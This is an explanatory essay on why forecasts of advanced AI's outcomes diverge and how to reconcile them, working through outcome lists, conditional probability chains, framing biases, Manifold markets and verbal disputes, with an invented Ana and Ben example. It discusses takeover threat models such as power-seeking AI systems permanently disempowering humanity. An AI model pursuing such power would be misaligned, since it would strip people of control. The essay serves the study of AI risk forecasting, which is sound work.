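# Disagreement over the possible outcomes of advanced AI, and whether it can be adjudicated

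## What it means to disagree about the possible outcomes of advanced AI

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though their thresholds differ slightly. Informed people disagree about where it would lead. Some expect human extinction, some expect people to survive without control over their future, some expect great prosperity, and others expect AI to remain one more useful technology for decades. These views are hard to compare because people often start from different lists of possible outcomes.

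Greg Colbourn (2023), in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described two framings of the debate, one in which catastrophe is the default once AGI exists and one in which safety is. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects.) He asked people whose estimates were low but still high enough to worry them, between 1% and 10%, "what is happening in the other 90-99%?" A day later he added that detailed stories of doom were plentiful and that he wanted equally detailed stories of things going right.

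A person who gives one outcome of advanced AI a 5% chance leaves the other 95% of the forecast unspecified. A complete forecast lists the possible outcomes and assigns a probability to each, and two people can disagree about the list or the probabilities.

### Outcomes, weights and suppositions

A person's outcome space is the set of outcomes they treat as possible when they assign probabilities. A partition divides that space into outcomes so that exactly one of them will come true. A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it, and their credences over a partition add up to 100%.

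*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record) and members of the public how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They answered on a scale that Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average, the experts gave a 35% probability to Level 8 (comparable to electricity), 24% to Level 9 (agriculture) and 11% to Level 10 (the rise of humans), leaving 30% for all lower levels. But the scale measures only the size of the impact, so an expert who expects extinction and one who expects a golden age could both give Level 10 a high probability.

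Nobody can be sure of having thought of every outcome, so a list of named outcomes needs one more entry, "something not on this list", called the catch-all.

A prior is the set of credences a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. People often base their prior about a new technology on a reference class, a group of past cases that seem similar. Two people can read the same evidence with equal care and still disagree because their priors differed. In his reply to Colbourn's post, Joshua Blake started from the rule that most specific hypotheses are wrong, so he doubted that AGI would be a strong optimiser, a system that pursues a goal at all costs. Colbourn replied that they had different priors. He thought the claim that strong optimisers would *not* appear was the specific hypothesis that needed a reason.

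Conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. Colbourn wrote his as p(doom|AGI), where the bar means "given". The rule that connects the pieces is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

and it extends to longer chains. David Johnston used such a chain to answer Colbourn. He gave 99% to people making at least a common-sense investment in keeping AI controllable. Next came 65% for the absence of any sudden change that breaks that control, and then 70% for human politics, with AI's help, producing an acceptable result. Multiplied together, 0.99 × 0.65 × 0.70 comes to about 0.45. This 45% is Johnston's credence in one route to an acceptable outcome. He thought there were others, such as worlds where the problem is harder and people invest more in solving it, but he put no number on them. Anyone who subtracts 45 from 100 and calls the rest his probability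 of doom has overstated it. (He also asked readers not to take the figures too seriously.)

### Four ways to differ

Two people may report different probabilities of catastrophe because one considers an outcome the other has left out, they draw the lines between outcomes differently, they assign different probabilities to the same outcomes, or they have different systems and dates in mind. Disputes usually involve more than one of these differences.

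A person may leave out an outcome because they have never thought of it, or because they have heard of it and dismissed it without giving it a probability. Dismissing an outcome this way is different from giving it a low probability, which evidence can raise. Someone who gives extinction a probability of 0.1% should raise it to about 1% after an observation that is ten times as probable if extinction is coming as if it is not. Someone who has dismissed extinction has no probability to raise, and will explain the same observation by the outcomes they still consider.

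Participants in online debates about AI risk have suggested that many machine-learning researchers omit outcomes in this way because they distrust abstract arguments that lack direct empirical support. An outcome that rests mainly on such arguments would never become a stable part of their outcome space, though they may still give it a percentage when surveyed. The suggestion is hard to test because someone who omits an outcome can give the same survey answer as someone who has a small but real credence in it. This is a reason to ask people which outcomes they plan around, as well as what percentage they would give.

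People who worry about AI can overlook possible outcomes too, which is why Colbourn asked for good scenarios. A respondent who writes as titotal offered eight, including friendly AI systems defeating rogue ones and a series of smaller disasters leading the world to ban AGI. Colbourn objected to or doubted nearly all of them. He had already considered them, or did so on the spot, and gave them little weight, so his low estimate of the likelihood of good outcomes did not come from failing to imagine these eight.

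Lists of possible outcomes can divide the same possibilities differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, presents four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios in three groups, according to whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. The OECD lists a complete standstill separately, while the British grouping would presumably put it with a mild slowdown. If one official gave 30% to the OECD's "stalls" and another gave 30% to the British "slowed", they would appear to agree but might not, because the second figure would also cover a slowdown.

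The boundary between good and bad outcomes causes more trouble than the boundary between speeds. Matthew Barnett told Colbourn that his probability of doom was in the single digits if doom meant a sudden AI takeover that quickly kills everyone, and higher if it meant extinction or disempowerment from any cause. He thought the most likely future was one in which competition gives AI systems effective control of the world, while people retire on generous welfare payments and most are far better off than in 2023. Colbourn thought that slight flaws in those systems' values could erase nearly all the value of such a future, which he counted as an existential catastrophe even without a sudden extinction. The two men could therefore agree on every event up to the retirement and still disagree about whether the outcome was good.

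The same boundary came up in a *Manifold* prediction market about how an "okay" outcome with AGI would have come about. The threshold for "okay" was 20% of the maximum value. One commenter asked why 20% should count as okay but not 0.00002%, when even that fraction of what the universe offers might feel wonderful to the people living in it.

Two people may agree on the possible outcomes and the boundaries between them, but assign them different probabilities. Most people picture this kind of disagreement when they hear that experts disagree. On the Silver scale, experts who took part in both of the institute's surveys expected an average level of 8.06, superforecasters 7.89 and the public 7.25.

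Single figures like these make the parties look more certain than they are. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. Two experts' best guesses may be far apart even though each gives the other's answer a real chance.

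Matching weights can be just as misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes panellists who agreed on the direction of AI's effects but disagreed deeply about why. Some saw the high valuations and rapid construction of data centres as a bubble. Others expected AI agents to let companies raise revenue sharply without hiring. These panellists would react in opposite ways to a crash in AI shares, even if they had assigned the same weights beforehand.

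**Different systems and dates.** The same forecasters give different forecasts for different AI systems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

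| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose one person has the slow world in mind and considers outcomes up to 2050, while another has the rapid world in mind and considers outcomes up to 2100. The first gives a probability of 1% and the second gives 10%. They could hold the same view in every respect and never find out, because their estimates are for different scenarios and periods.

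Colbourn and titotal came close to this, because they used "AGI" to mean different systems. The first of titotal's eight scenarios was that AGI would fall short of the hype and keep flaws that make world domination impossible. Colbourn answered, "The premise is that we have AGI." But titotal had accepted that premise, and meant a system that counts as AGI and is still too flawed to conquer humanity. Colbourn meant one that could very quickly learn to overcome such flaws.

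### Ana and Ben

Two invented people, Ana and Ben, differ in all four ways at once.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| What they suppose | Advanced AI arrives by 2050 | Nothing |
| Credences | 40% human extinction | 90% AI as an ordinary technology |
| | 20% human survival without control | 9% recoverable harm |
| | 40% a good outcome | 1% catastrophe |
| Date by which the outcome happens | None given | 2050 |

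At first sight Ana is forty times as worried as Ben. But her 40% is conditional and his 1% is not, and the gap between them depends on a number Ben has not given: his credence that advanced AI will arrive by 2050. Call that credence *q*. Ben's 1% has to cover every catastrophe by 2050, including any in worlds where advanced AI does arrive, so

P(catastrophe by 2050 | advanced AI by 2050) ≤ 1% / *q*

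If Ben thinks advanced AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2050, his credence in catastrophe given that it arrives by then is at most 1.25%, and he and Ana disagree widely about how dangerous it is. If he thinks the chance is only 2%, that credence could be as high as 50%. He could then think advanced AI is more dangerous than Ana does, and their disagreement would be about when it will arrive. Ana's estimate also covers an extinction in 2070 caused by a system built in 2049, which Ben's excludes because it stops at 2050.

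Their lists also cover different outcomes. Ana has no entry for AI as an ordinary technology, because her supposition rules it out. Ben has no entry for people surviving without control, or for advanced AI that arrives and goes well. His three numbers still add up to 100%, so he has either given those outcomes no weight or included them in other entries without saying which ones. Neither list has a catch-all entry. Ana and Ben need to merge the two lists before they can tell how much of their dispute is real.

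### The spread of forecasts in 2026

Real forecasters disagree about as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats all four of its scenarios for 2030 as plausible, from systems that still depend on detailed prompting and human review to systems that match or surpass people in cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median year of 2047. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives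 much earlier dates, though for a narrower milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. By August, the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines.

The suppositions behind these dates differ as much as Ana's and Ben's. The institute's median year of 2050 supposes that AGI arrives this century, so it does not mean even odds of AGI by 2050. A forecaster who held both of the median expert's answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters conceded that they had not been clear whether they were predicting when milestones would appear in the real world or when they would appear if nothing, such as government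 intervention, slowed AI down. Their supplementary materials implied the real world, while some of them explicitly assumed no slowdown. Their forecasts are now conditional on progress as fast as is technically feasible. A sceptic who expects regulation to delay AI by ten years could therefore accept all their dates.

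## Putting both parties' outcomes on one list

Ana's 40% and Ben's 1% are answers to different questions, so Ana and Ben first need a list of outcomes that both of them can put numbers on. They can make this list in five steps.

1. Each writes a list alone. If Ben reads Ana's list first, he is likely to argue with her entries and forget to add his own.
2. They fix the system they are talking about, the date by which it must arrive and the date by which the outcome must have happened.
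3. They cross the two lists. They divide the outcomes by every distinction that either list draws, strike out the combinations that cannot occur, and join those that neither of them needs to keep apart.
4. They add a catch-all.
5. They assign numbers again from scratch. They cannot copy the old ones across, because an entry with the same wording may now cover less.

The list is detailed enough when neither party has to split an entry to state their view. It may have to be more detailed if they want to use it to choose policies. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a remedy for one bad scenario can worsen another. Some risks are a reason to restrict access to the strongest models, while the risk that a few people gain too much power is a reason to widen it. Two officials who agree on a 10% chance of "catastrophe" may therefore want opposite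 laws, and a list with only that entry would not show why.

### Ana and Ben's merged list

Ana and Ben agree to forecast what AI systems built by the end of 2050 will have led to by the end of 2060. Ana's forecast had no end date, but she expects any disaster within ten years of the AI's arrival, so the new limit doesn't change her forecast. Ben's forecast stopped in 2050, and he thinks the extra decade makes little difference.

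The new list combines three distinctions from Ana's and Ben's old lists. Ana's supposition separates worlds with advanced AI from worlds without it. Her entries separate extinction, survival without control, and everything better. Ben's entries separate recoverable harm from no serious harm. Together these give twelve combinations, but Ben's distinction matters only where people keep control, which reduces the number to eight. Ana and Ben then assume, for now, that only advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so they remove two more, leaving six. Adding one catch-all entry for worlds with advanced AI and another for worlds without it brings the list back to eight.

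| Outcome by the end of 2060 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **No advanced AI by 2050** | **20%** | **90%** |
| AI is an ordinary technology | 15% | 83% |
| Recoverable harm | 4% | 6% |
| Something not on this list | 1% | 1% |
| **Advanced AI by 2050** | **80%** | **10%** |
| Human extinction | 32% | 0.2% |
| Human survival without control | 16% | 0.8% |
| People keep control after recoverable harm | 10% | 3% |
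| People keep control without such harm | 18% | 5% |
| Something not on this list | 4% | 1% |

Ben had given 90% to AI as an ordinary technology. He now sees that 5 of those 90 percentage points belonged to worlds where advanced AI arrives and goes well, and another 2 to outcomes he had not thought about. Ana's "good outcome" had likewise included worlds where serious harm comes first.

If both count extinction and survival without control as catastrophe, the totals are 48% for Ana and 1% for Ben. Each total is a product:

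P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI by 2050) × P(catastrophe | advanced AI by 2050)

Ana's probability that advanced AI arrives and leads to catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and Ben's is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Hers is 48 times his because she thinks arrival is 8 times as likely and catastrophe after arrival 6 times as likely. These two disagreements are similar in size, and evidence about one may have no bearing on the other. A study of how fast AI is improving could bring their estimates of arrival together without reducing their disagreement about whether people would keep control.

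Ratios are better than percentage points for comparing the two disagreements, because they don't depend on which view Ben changes first. If he adopts Ana's view of arrival and then her view of what follows, his total rises from 1% to 8% and then to 48%. In the opposite order, it rises from 1% to 6% and then to 48%. In both orders, the second change accounts for most of the gap in points, but adopting her view of arrival always multiplies his total by 8, and adopting her view of what follows always multiplies it by 6.

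The calculation assumes that only advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Suppose Ana and Ben both gave a 1% chance to a catastrophe from weaker systems in worlds where advanced AI has not arrived by 2050. Ben thinks those worlds are very likely, so his total would nearly double to 1.9%, while Ana's would rise only to 48.2%. The gap between them would shrink from 48-fold to about 25-fold, even though neither had changed their mind about advanced AI.

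### How the division of a list moves the numbers

Even a correct partition can distort the numbers people assign to it. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their model, a person comparing a hypothesis A with its rival B gives A the probability

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

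where s is support, the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. If A consists of two parts, A₁ and A₂, then s(A) is at most s(A₁) + s(A₂). Naming the parts (psychologists call this unpacking) can therefore raise the probability of A, although A is the same event as before.

In one experiment, Stanford students estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single entry gave it 58% on average. Others judged its parts and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. More than nine in ten American deaths are natural, so the estimate from the separate parts was more accurate in this case. Splitting an outcome into parts can remind people of things they had forgotten, but it also raises the estimate for whichever side's outcomes someone chooses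 to split. If only one party's outcomes are split, the list favours that party.

A second effect comes from the number of entries. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found in five studies that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for all the entries in front of them. Their explanation was that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. Knowledge of the subject weakened the effect, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. An experiment by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003) makes the mechanism easy to see. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities and a starting point of 1/2. The second suggests seven and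 a starting point of 1/7. People's answers leaned towards the starting point that their wording suggested. (Whether equal shares are ever a *justified* starting point is a separate question.)

The effect could badly distort Ana and Ben's list. Suppose each probability they write down lies a fifth of the way from their real belief to an equal share. Two of the eight entries are catastrophes, so equal shares would give catastrophe 25%. Ben would write 5.8% where he believes 1%, and Ana 43.4% where she believes 48%. Their answers would differ about 7-fold, although their beliefs differ 48-fold, and they might wrongly conclude that the exercise had brought them closer together.

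The simplest protection is to ask the broad questions first. Ana and Ben should each estimate the probability of arrival, then of catastrophe given arrival, and only then divide those totals among the more specific outcomes. They can also answer again using a list that divides the outcomes differently and check whether their totals change.

### One chain or many routes

Published arguments about AI risk tend to follow one of two patterns. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if catastrophe requires several conditions to hold together, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. It gives Joseph Carlsmith as an example of the first and Nate Soares, who also wrote a long reply to Carlsmith, as an example of the second.

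In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the path to existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The premises concern "APS" systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Unlike advanced AI, they need not outperform people at nearly all cognitive work. Carlsmith used "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically have. Multiplying his credences gives the right-hand column below.

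| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Chance that the chain first breaks here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 31.2% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.3% |
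| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 8.1% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |
| All six hold | | 5.1% |

This layout turns the chain into a partition, which Ana and Ben could cross with their own. For instance, the 8.1% in the fifth row covers worlds in which power-seeking AI does over a trillion dollars of damage but people do not permanently lose power. Ben might classify many of these as recoverable harm.

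The other 94.9% is not Carlsmith's credence in a good outcome, because his 5.1% estimate leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people. These could happen in worlds where one of his premises fails. Even for power-seeking AI, he called 5.1% a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit all six premises. His low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%.

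Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the multi-step format was partly to blame for Carlsmith's low estimate of 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) argued that a person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of about 50%, so a chain of n steps comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever its subject. That is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six, with Carlsmith's estimate in between. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

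Soares tested whether splitting an argument into more steps lowered his own estimate. For a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument, which Carlsmith had published, Soares's credences were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. The six-step version lowered his estimate by about eight points, to 69%, and he thought both results were too low. Carlsmith's own credences for the three steps were 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%, the same as his six-step result. That is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't affect his estimate, because he had tried to make the versions consistent.

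Eight points is small next to the gap between 77% and 5%. The method that gave 8 × 6 for Ana and Ben also works here. Soares's credences are 1.3 times Carlsmith's on whether the systems will be feasible by 2070, 2.7 times on whether safe ones will be much harder to build, and 4.75 times on whether deployed systems would then disempower humanity. These multiply to about 17, which accounts for the whole gap. Both men gave reasons for their views on the last question, where the factor is largest. Soares thought few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage yet too weak to kill everyone, so he expected little warning. He also expected people to waste any warning they got, as he thought they had with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith thought that an AI system that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

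Soares thought a fair test would also write *survival* as a chain of conditions. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) turns out to be fairly easy, and the research culture is competent. Someone trying to look uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, and get a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether humanity really needs all three, and that it surely has some chance of surviving with only two. He thought multiplying is right for claims that really do require several things to be true at once, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, but that not all claims are like this.

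Eight months later, Soares, posting as So8res (2022), wrote out the survival chain at length in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He listed more than a dozen things that have to go right in world politics, in alignment research and inside the leading AI organisations, and put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He gave no probabilities for the individual items. He also conceded that the chance of survival is greater than the product of their individual probabilities because the items are correlated, since a civilisation able to solve one of these problems is probably better at the others too. In a comment, titotal objected that the argument needed an unstated premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If such a system could lose, people could fail at several items on the list and still survive.

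Correlation can change the answer a great deal. Imagine three challenges, and an even chance that humanity is competent. A competent humanity meets each challenge with a probability of 90%, an incompetent one with a probability of 10%. Before anything has happened, each challenge on its own has a 50% chance of being met, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The true chance of meeting all three is

½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

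or almost three times as much. Anyone who multiplies has to use the conditional probabilities, which here are 50%, then 82%, then 89%, because each success is evidence of competence. Few people raise their numbers that steeply while filling in a form. The error works against whichever outcome the author has written as a chain, so it lowers catastrophe in Carlsmith's format and survival in Soares's.

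The probability estimated from a chain of conditions is also too low if the outcome can happen without one of them. The estimate from a list of separate routes is too high if the reader adds up the probabilities of overlapping routes, or gives each route a few per cent just because it is listed. Whoever merges the two parties' lists should therefore work out Ana's catastrophes and Ben's good outcomes to the same depth, including the necessary conditions and alternative routes for each.

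### Yudkowsky's market on how things might go well

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute and is at least as pessimistic as Soares, has run the best-known attempt to put the good outcomes on one list. In his Manifold prediction market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders bet play money, called mana (Ṁ), on why things would go well. An outcome counts as okay if it reaches at least 20% of the maximum value and people alive today do not die or suffer some other awful fate. Yudkowsky defined the maximum by reference to Coherent Extrapolated Volition, his proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

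The table lists the options in shortened form, with prices from three saved copies of the page. The number at the top of each column is the count shown under the title, apparently the number of traders.

| Reason for the okay outcome | 582 | 585 | 593 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A worldwide halt lasts until people have enhanced their own minds | 1.1% | 1.3% | 3% |
| B. Humanity delays AI and makes a tremendous effort on alignment | 9% | 6% | 6% |
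| C. Alignment is easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 13% | 7% | 9% |
| D. Early AGIs work honestly with people on aligning their successors | 11% | 1% | 1.3% |
| E. An unalignable AGI's strange motives happen to fill the universe with cheerful conscious life | 1.5% | 33% | 1.3% |
| F. An amazingly clever trick gets good results from an unalignable AGI | 6% | – | – |
| G. No AI can become capable enough to do without human cooperation | 1.2% | – | – |
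| H. Competing AGIs hold each other in balance, with humanity included | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |
| I. Progress is gradual enough for safe experiments | 7% | 5% | 18% |
| J. Something simple "just works", such as training an AI to be kind | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| K. A new kind of AI, much easier to align, overtakes deep learning | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| L. Civilisation collapses first and a wiser one replaces it | 1% | – | 1.9% |
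| M. AI does the alignment research | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| N. A crash programme makes some people clever enough to solve alignment | – | – | – |
| O. Early AI makes civilisation saner and better coordinated | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Something wonderful that no option describes well | 9% | 8% | 16% |

A dash marks an option that the page did not display, presumably because its price was below 1%. The wording of N comes from a duplicate market on Manifold. A joke option, at 1.3% in the first copy, was about arguments that make okay outcomes look more likely by splitting them into many categories.

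Yudkowsky gave the same warning seriously in the market's description. People assign more probability to an outcome when it is split into many parts and the alternative is left whole. He said he could write fifteen stories about how things might go well, giving readers fifteen chances to misjudge a story's plausibility, without making a good outcome any more likely. The prices don't measure how likely a good outcome is, because they are conditional on one happening and add up to 100%. Two traders could agree on every price even if one thought extinction almost certain and the other thought it almost impossible.

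The three copies show the same market, with the same options and description, but someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that traders thought a lucky accident was the most likely route to a good future. The copies are undated, but all contain a clarification dated 2 July 2025, so none is older than that. Manifold also shows a count, which gives their order if it only ever rises. Option E stood at 3% when the count was 559, 1.9% at 578, 1.5% at 582, 33% at 585, and 1.3% at 593, so it jumped to 33% and fell back while the count increased by eleven.

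No comment on the page explains the spike, but several show how easily one can happen. One trader said the probabilities were very easy to move. Another reported on Manifold that, according to the interface, a bet of Ṁ3 would raise one option from 0% to 10%. Option K once went to 80%, apparently because of one trader who believed in it strongly and who said he bet mainly to convey information to people with influence over research. The 33% may reflect one person betting a few mana, and it is not evidence of what traders as a group believed.

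The steadier prices have problems too. The market can pay out only after AGI has arrived and things have gone well, which could take decades. Traders who cannot expect to collect have little reason to correct a bad price, and some reason to bet on what other traders will do next. One trader called the market a "keynesian beauty contest", after Keynes's comparison of investors to newspaper readers who try to guess which faces other readers will find prettiest. Another expected people to argue about which option had come true when none had. The market may also never pay out. The chance that it will resolve as N/A, meaning no option wins, was 29% in a related market, according to Manifold.

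The list of options is still useful, though Ben could fairly complain that nearly every option supposes that AGI is as powerful as Yudkowsky expects and that something rescues humanity from it. Ben's view that AI will stay an ordinary technology fits only option G, which never rose above 2% in any of the five copies. That low price may reflect who trades in such a market more than how likely Ben is to be right.

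### Signs of a faulty list

The easiest fault to spot is probabilities that do not add up. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger sorted the market's scenarios by tags, and Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome* lets people bet on the tags. "Brakes hit" stood at 52% and "Brakes not hit" at 28%, for a total of 80%. At least one price was wrong, unless a fifth of okay outcomes fit neither description. Most of the tags can be true together, so they are useful for describing outcomes but do not form a partition.

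Overlap between options is harder to see when their prices must add up to 100%, as in the main market. Yudkowsky noted in option O that it does not exclude all the others. When a commenter described a future in which people with AI keep other AIs in check, another suggested that this was option H and added that several options seemed to overlap. Ana and Ben can test their own list by writing down a dozen specific futures and separately deciding which entry each one belongs under. If they put the same future under different entries, the boundary between those entries is too vague.

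Someone may also have to decide which outcomes each option on a list covers. One trader pointed out that option E could come about through careful alignment work, and Yudkowsky had to rule, in the July 2025 clarification, that such an outcome would count under another option. Anyone who had bet on E assuming it included that outcome had bet on something different from what the ruling said E covered.

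Ana and Ben should give the catch-all a new number each time they add an entry to the list, because its meaning may change. Manifold's version carries a note to this effect, so its price on a short list and its price on a long one are for different things.

A party who puts nearly all their probability on one entry probably had too little say in writing the list. Ben puts 83% on "AI is an ordinary technology", which could cover a collapse in investment, strict regulation or a long technical plateau. The version of Yudkowsky's market with user-submitted answers shows how much it matters who writes the list. Its three leading options were that "we create a truth economy", that Yudkowsky finally listens to one of the traders, and that he has been working on the wrong problem all along.

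## Checking whether the parties disagree about words, values or facts

Ana thinks there is a 16% chance that people survive without control over their future, and Ben puts the chance at 0.8%. Their merged list shows this gap but not the reason for it. They may expect different events, or they may expect much the same events but use the word "control" differently. They may also agree on the events and the word's meaning but disagree about how bad the result would be.

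A dispute is verbal if the parties agree about what will happen and differ only over what to call it. It is conceptual if they understand each other's words but disagree about which categories are worth using, such as whether it makes sense to forecast "AGI". It is evaluative if they agree that something will happen but disagree about whether it is bad. It is factual if they disagree about what will happen or what causes what.

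It matters which kind of disagreement the parties have because each kind calls for a different response. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), a study of how podcast guests argue about AI risk, draws on earlier work that suggests translation for differences over words, research for differences over facts and causes, and negotiation for differences over values. Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. If Ana and Ben mistook a factual disagreement for a verbal one and declared it over, one of them could stay badly wrong about the future.

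### Banning the contested word

The best-known example of a verbal dispute comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always facing him from the far side. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so they have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

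*Verbal Disputes* (David Chalmers, 2011) calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what an expression in the sentence means. Chalmers's test for this, the method of elimination, has three steps.

1. The parties stop using the contested word.
2. They look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. This new disagreement must not be verbal too, and settling it must at least partly settle the old one.
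3. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was about more than words. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

The test of banning a disputed word is a rule of thumb, and it can fail when the word is so basic that no other words can replace it. "Bad" may be such a word. Two people who stop using it could still disagree but have no way to say so, which would make a dispute about values look like a dispute about words.

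Whether a dispute is verbal or factual also depends on who is arguing. Two people might agree that the man went round some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse. Their dispute over James's sentence would be factual. Similarly, a dispute over "AGI will arrive by 2030" can be verbal for one pair of people and factual for another.

Some verbal disputes are important. Chalmers gives the example of a court that has to decide whether an act was murder, and notes that calling something "torture" or "terrorism" can change how a community feels about it. People who agree on every fact can therefore have good reason to argue about how a word *ought* to be used, which philosophers call metalinguistic negotiation. Someone who wants "doom" to include a comfortable life under AI rule may be asking governments to work as hard to prevent that future as they would to prevent extinction.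 People can still argue about that demand directly if the word is banned.

### What people mean by "doom"

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that people often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and that the question had many versions with different answers. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most people" to mean more than half.

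| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by systems that people build | 15% |
| – by later systems that AI builds | 7% |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

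Christiano's probability of "doom" could be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the definition. The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. He warned that the numbers were rough, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The choice of definition changes his answer about fourfold, compared with the twofold variation he described from day to day.

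One commenter, whose own estimate was 80–90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%. After seeing that Christiano's figure was 46%, the commenter concluded that they disagreed less than it had seemed. The disagreement shrank without either of them learning anything new about AI, because part of it had been verbal.

The same definition can also hide a disagreement about what doom would consist of. According to another commenter, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put his probability of doom at about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. The commenter's own figures were 60% and 10%. The two nearly agree about extinction by 2050 but differ on the rest of "doom", to which Buterin gives at most 3 percentage points and the commenter gives 50. Buterin may think such outcomes unlikely, or he may not count all of them as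 doom. Finding out which would require asking him about each outcome separately, without using the word "doom".

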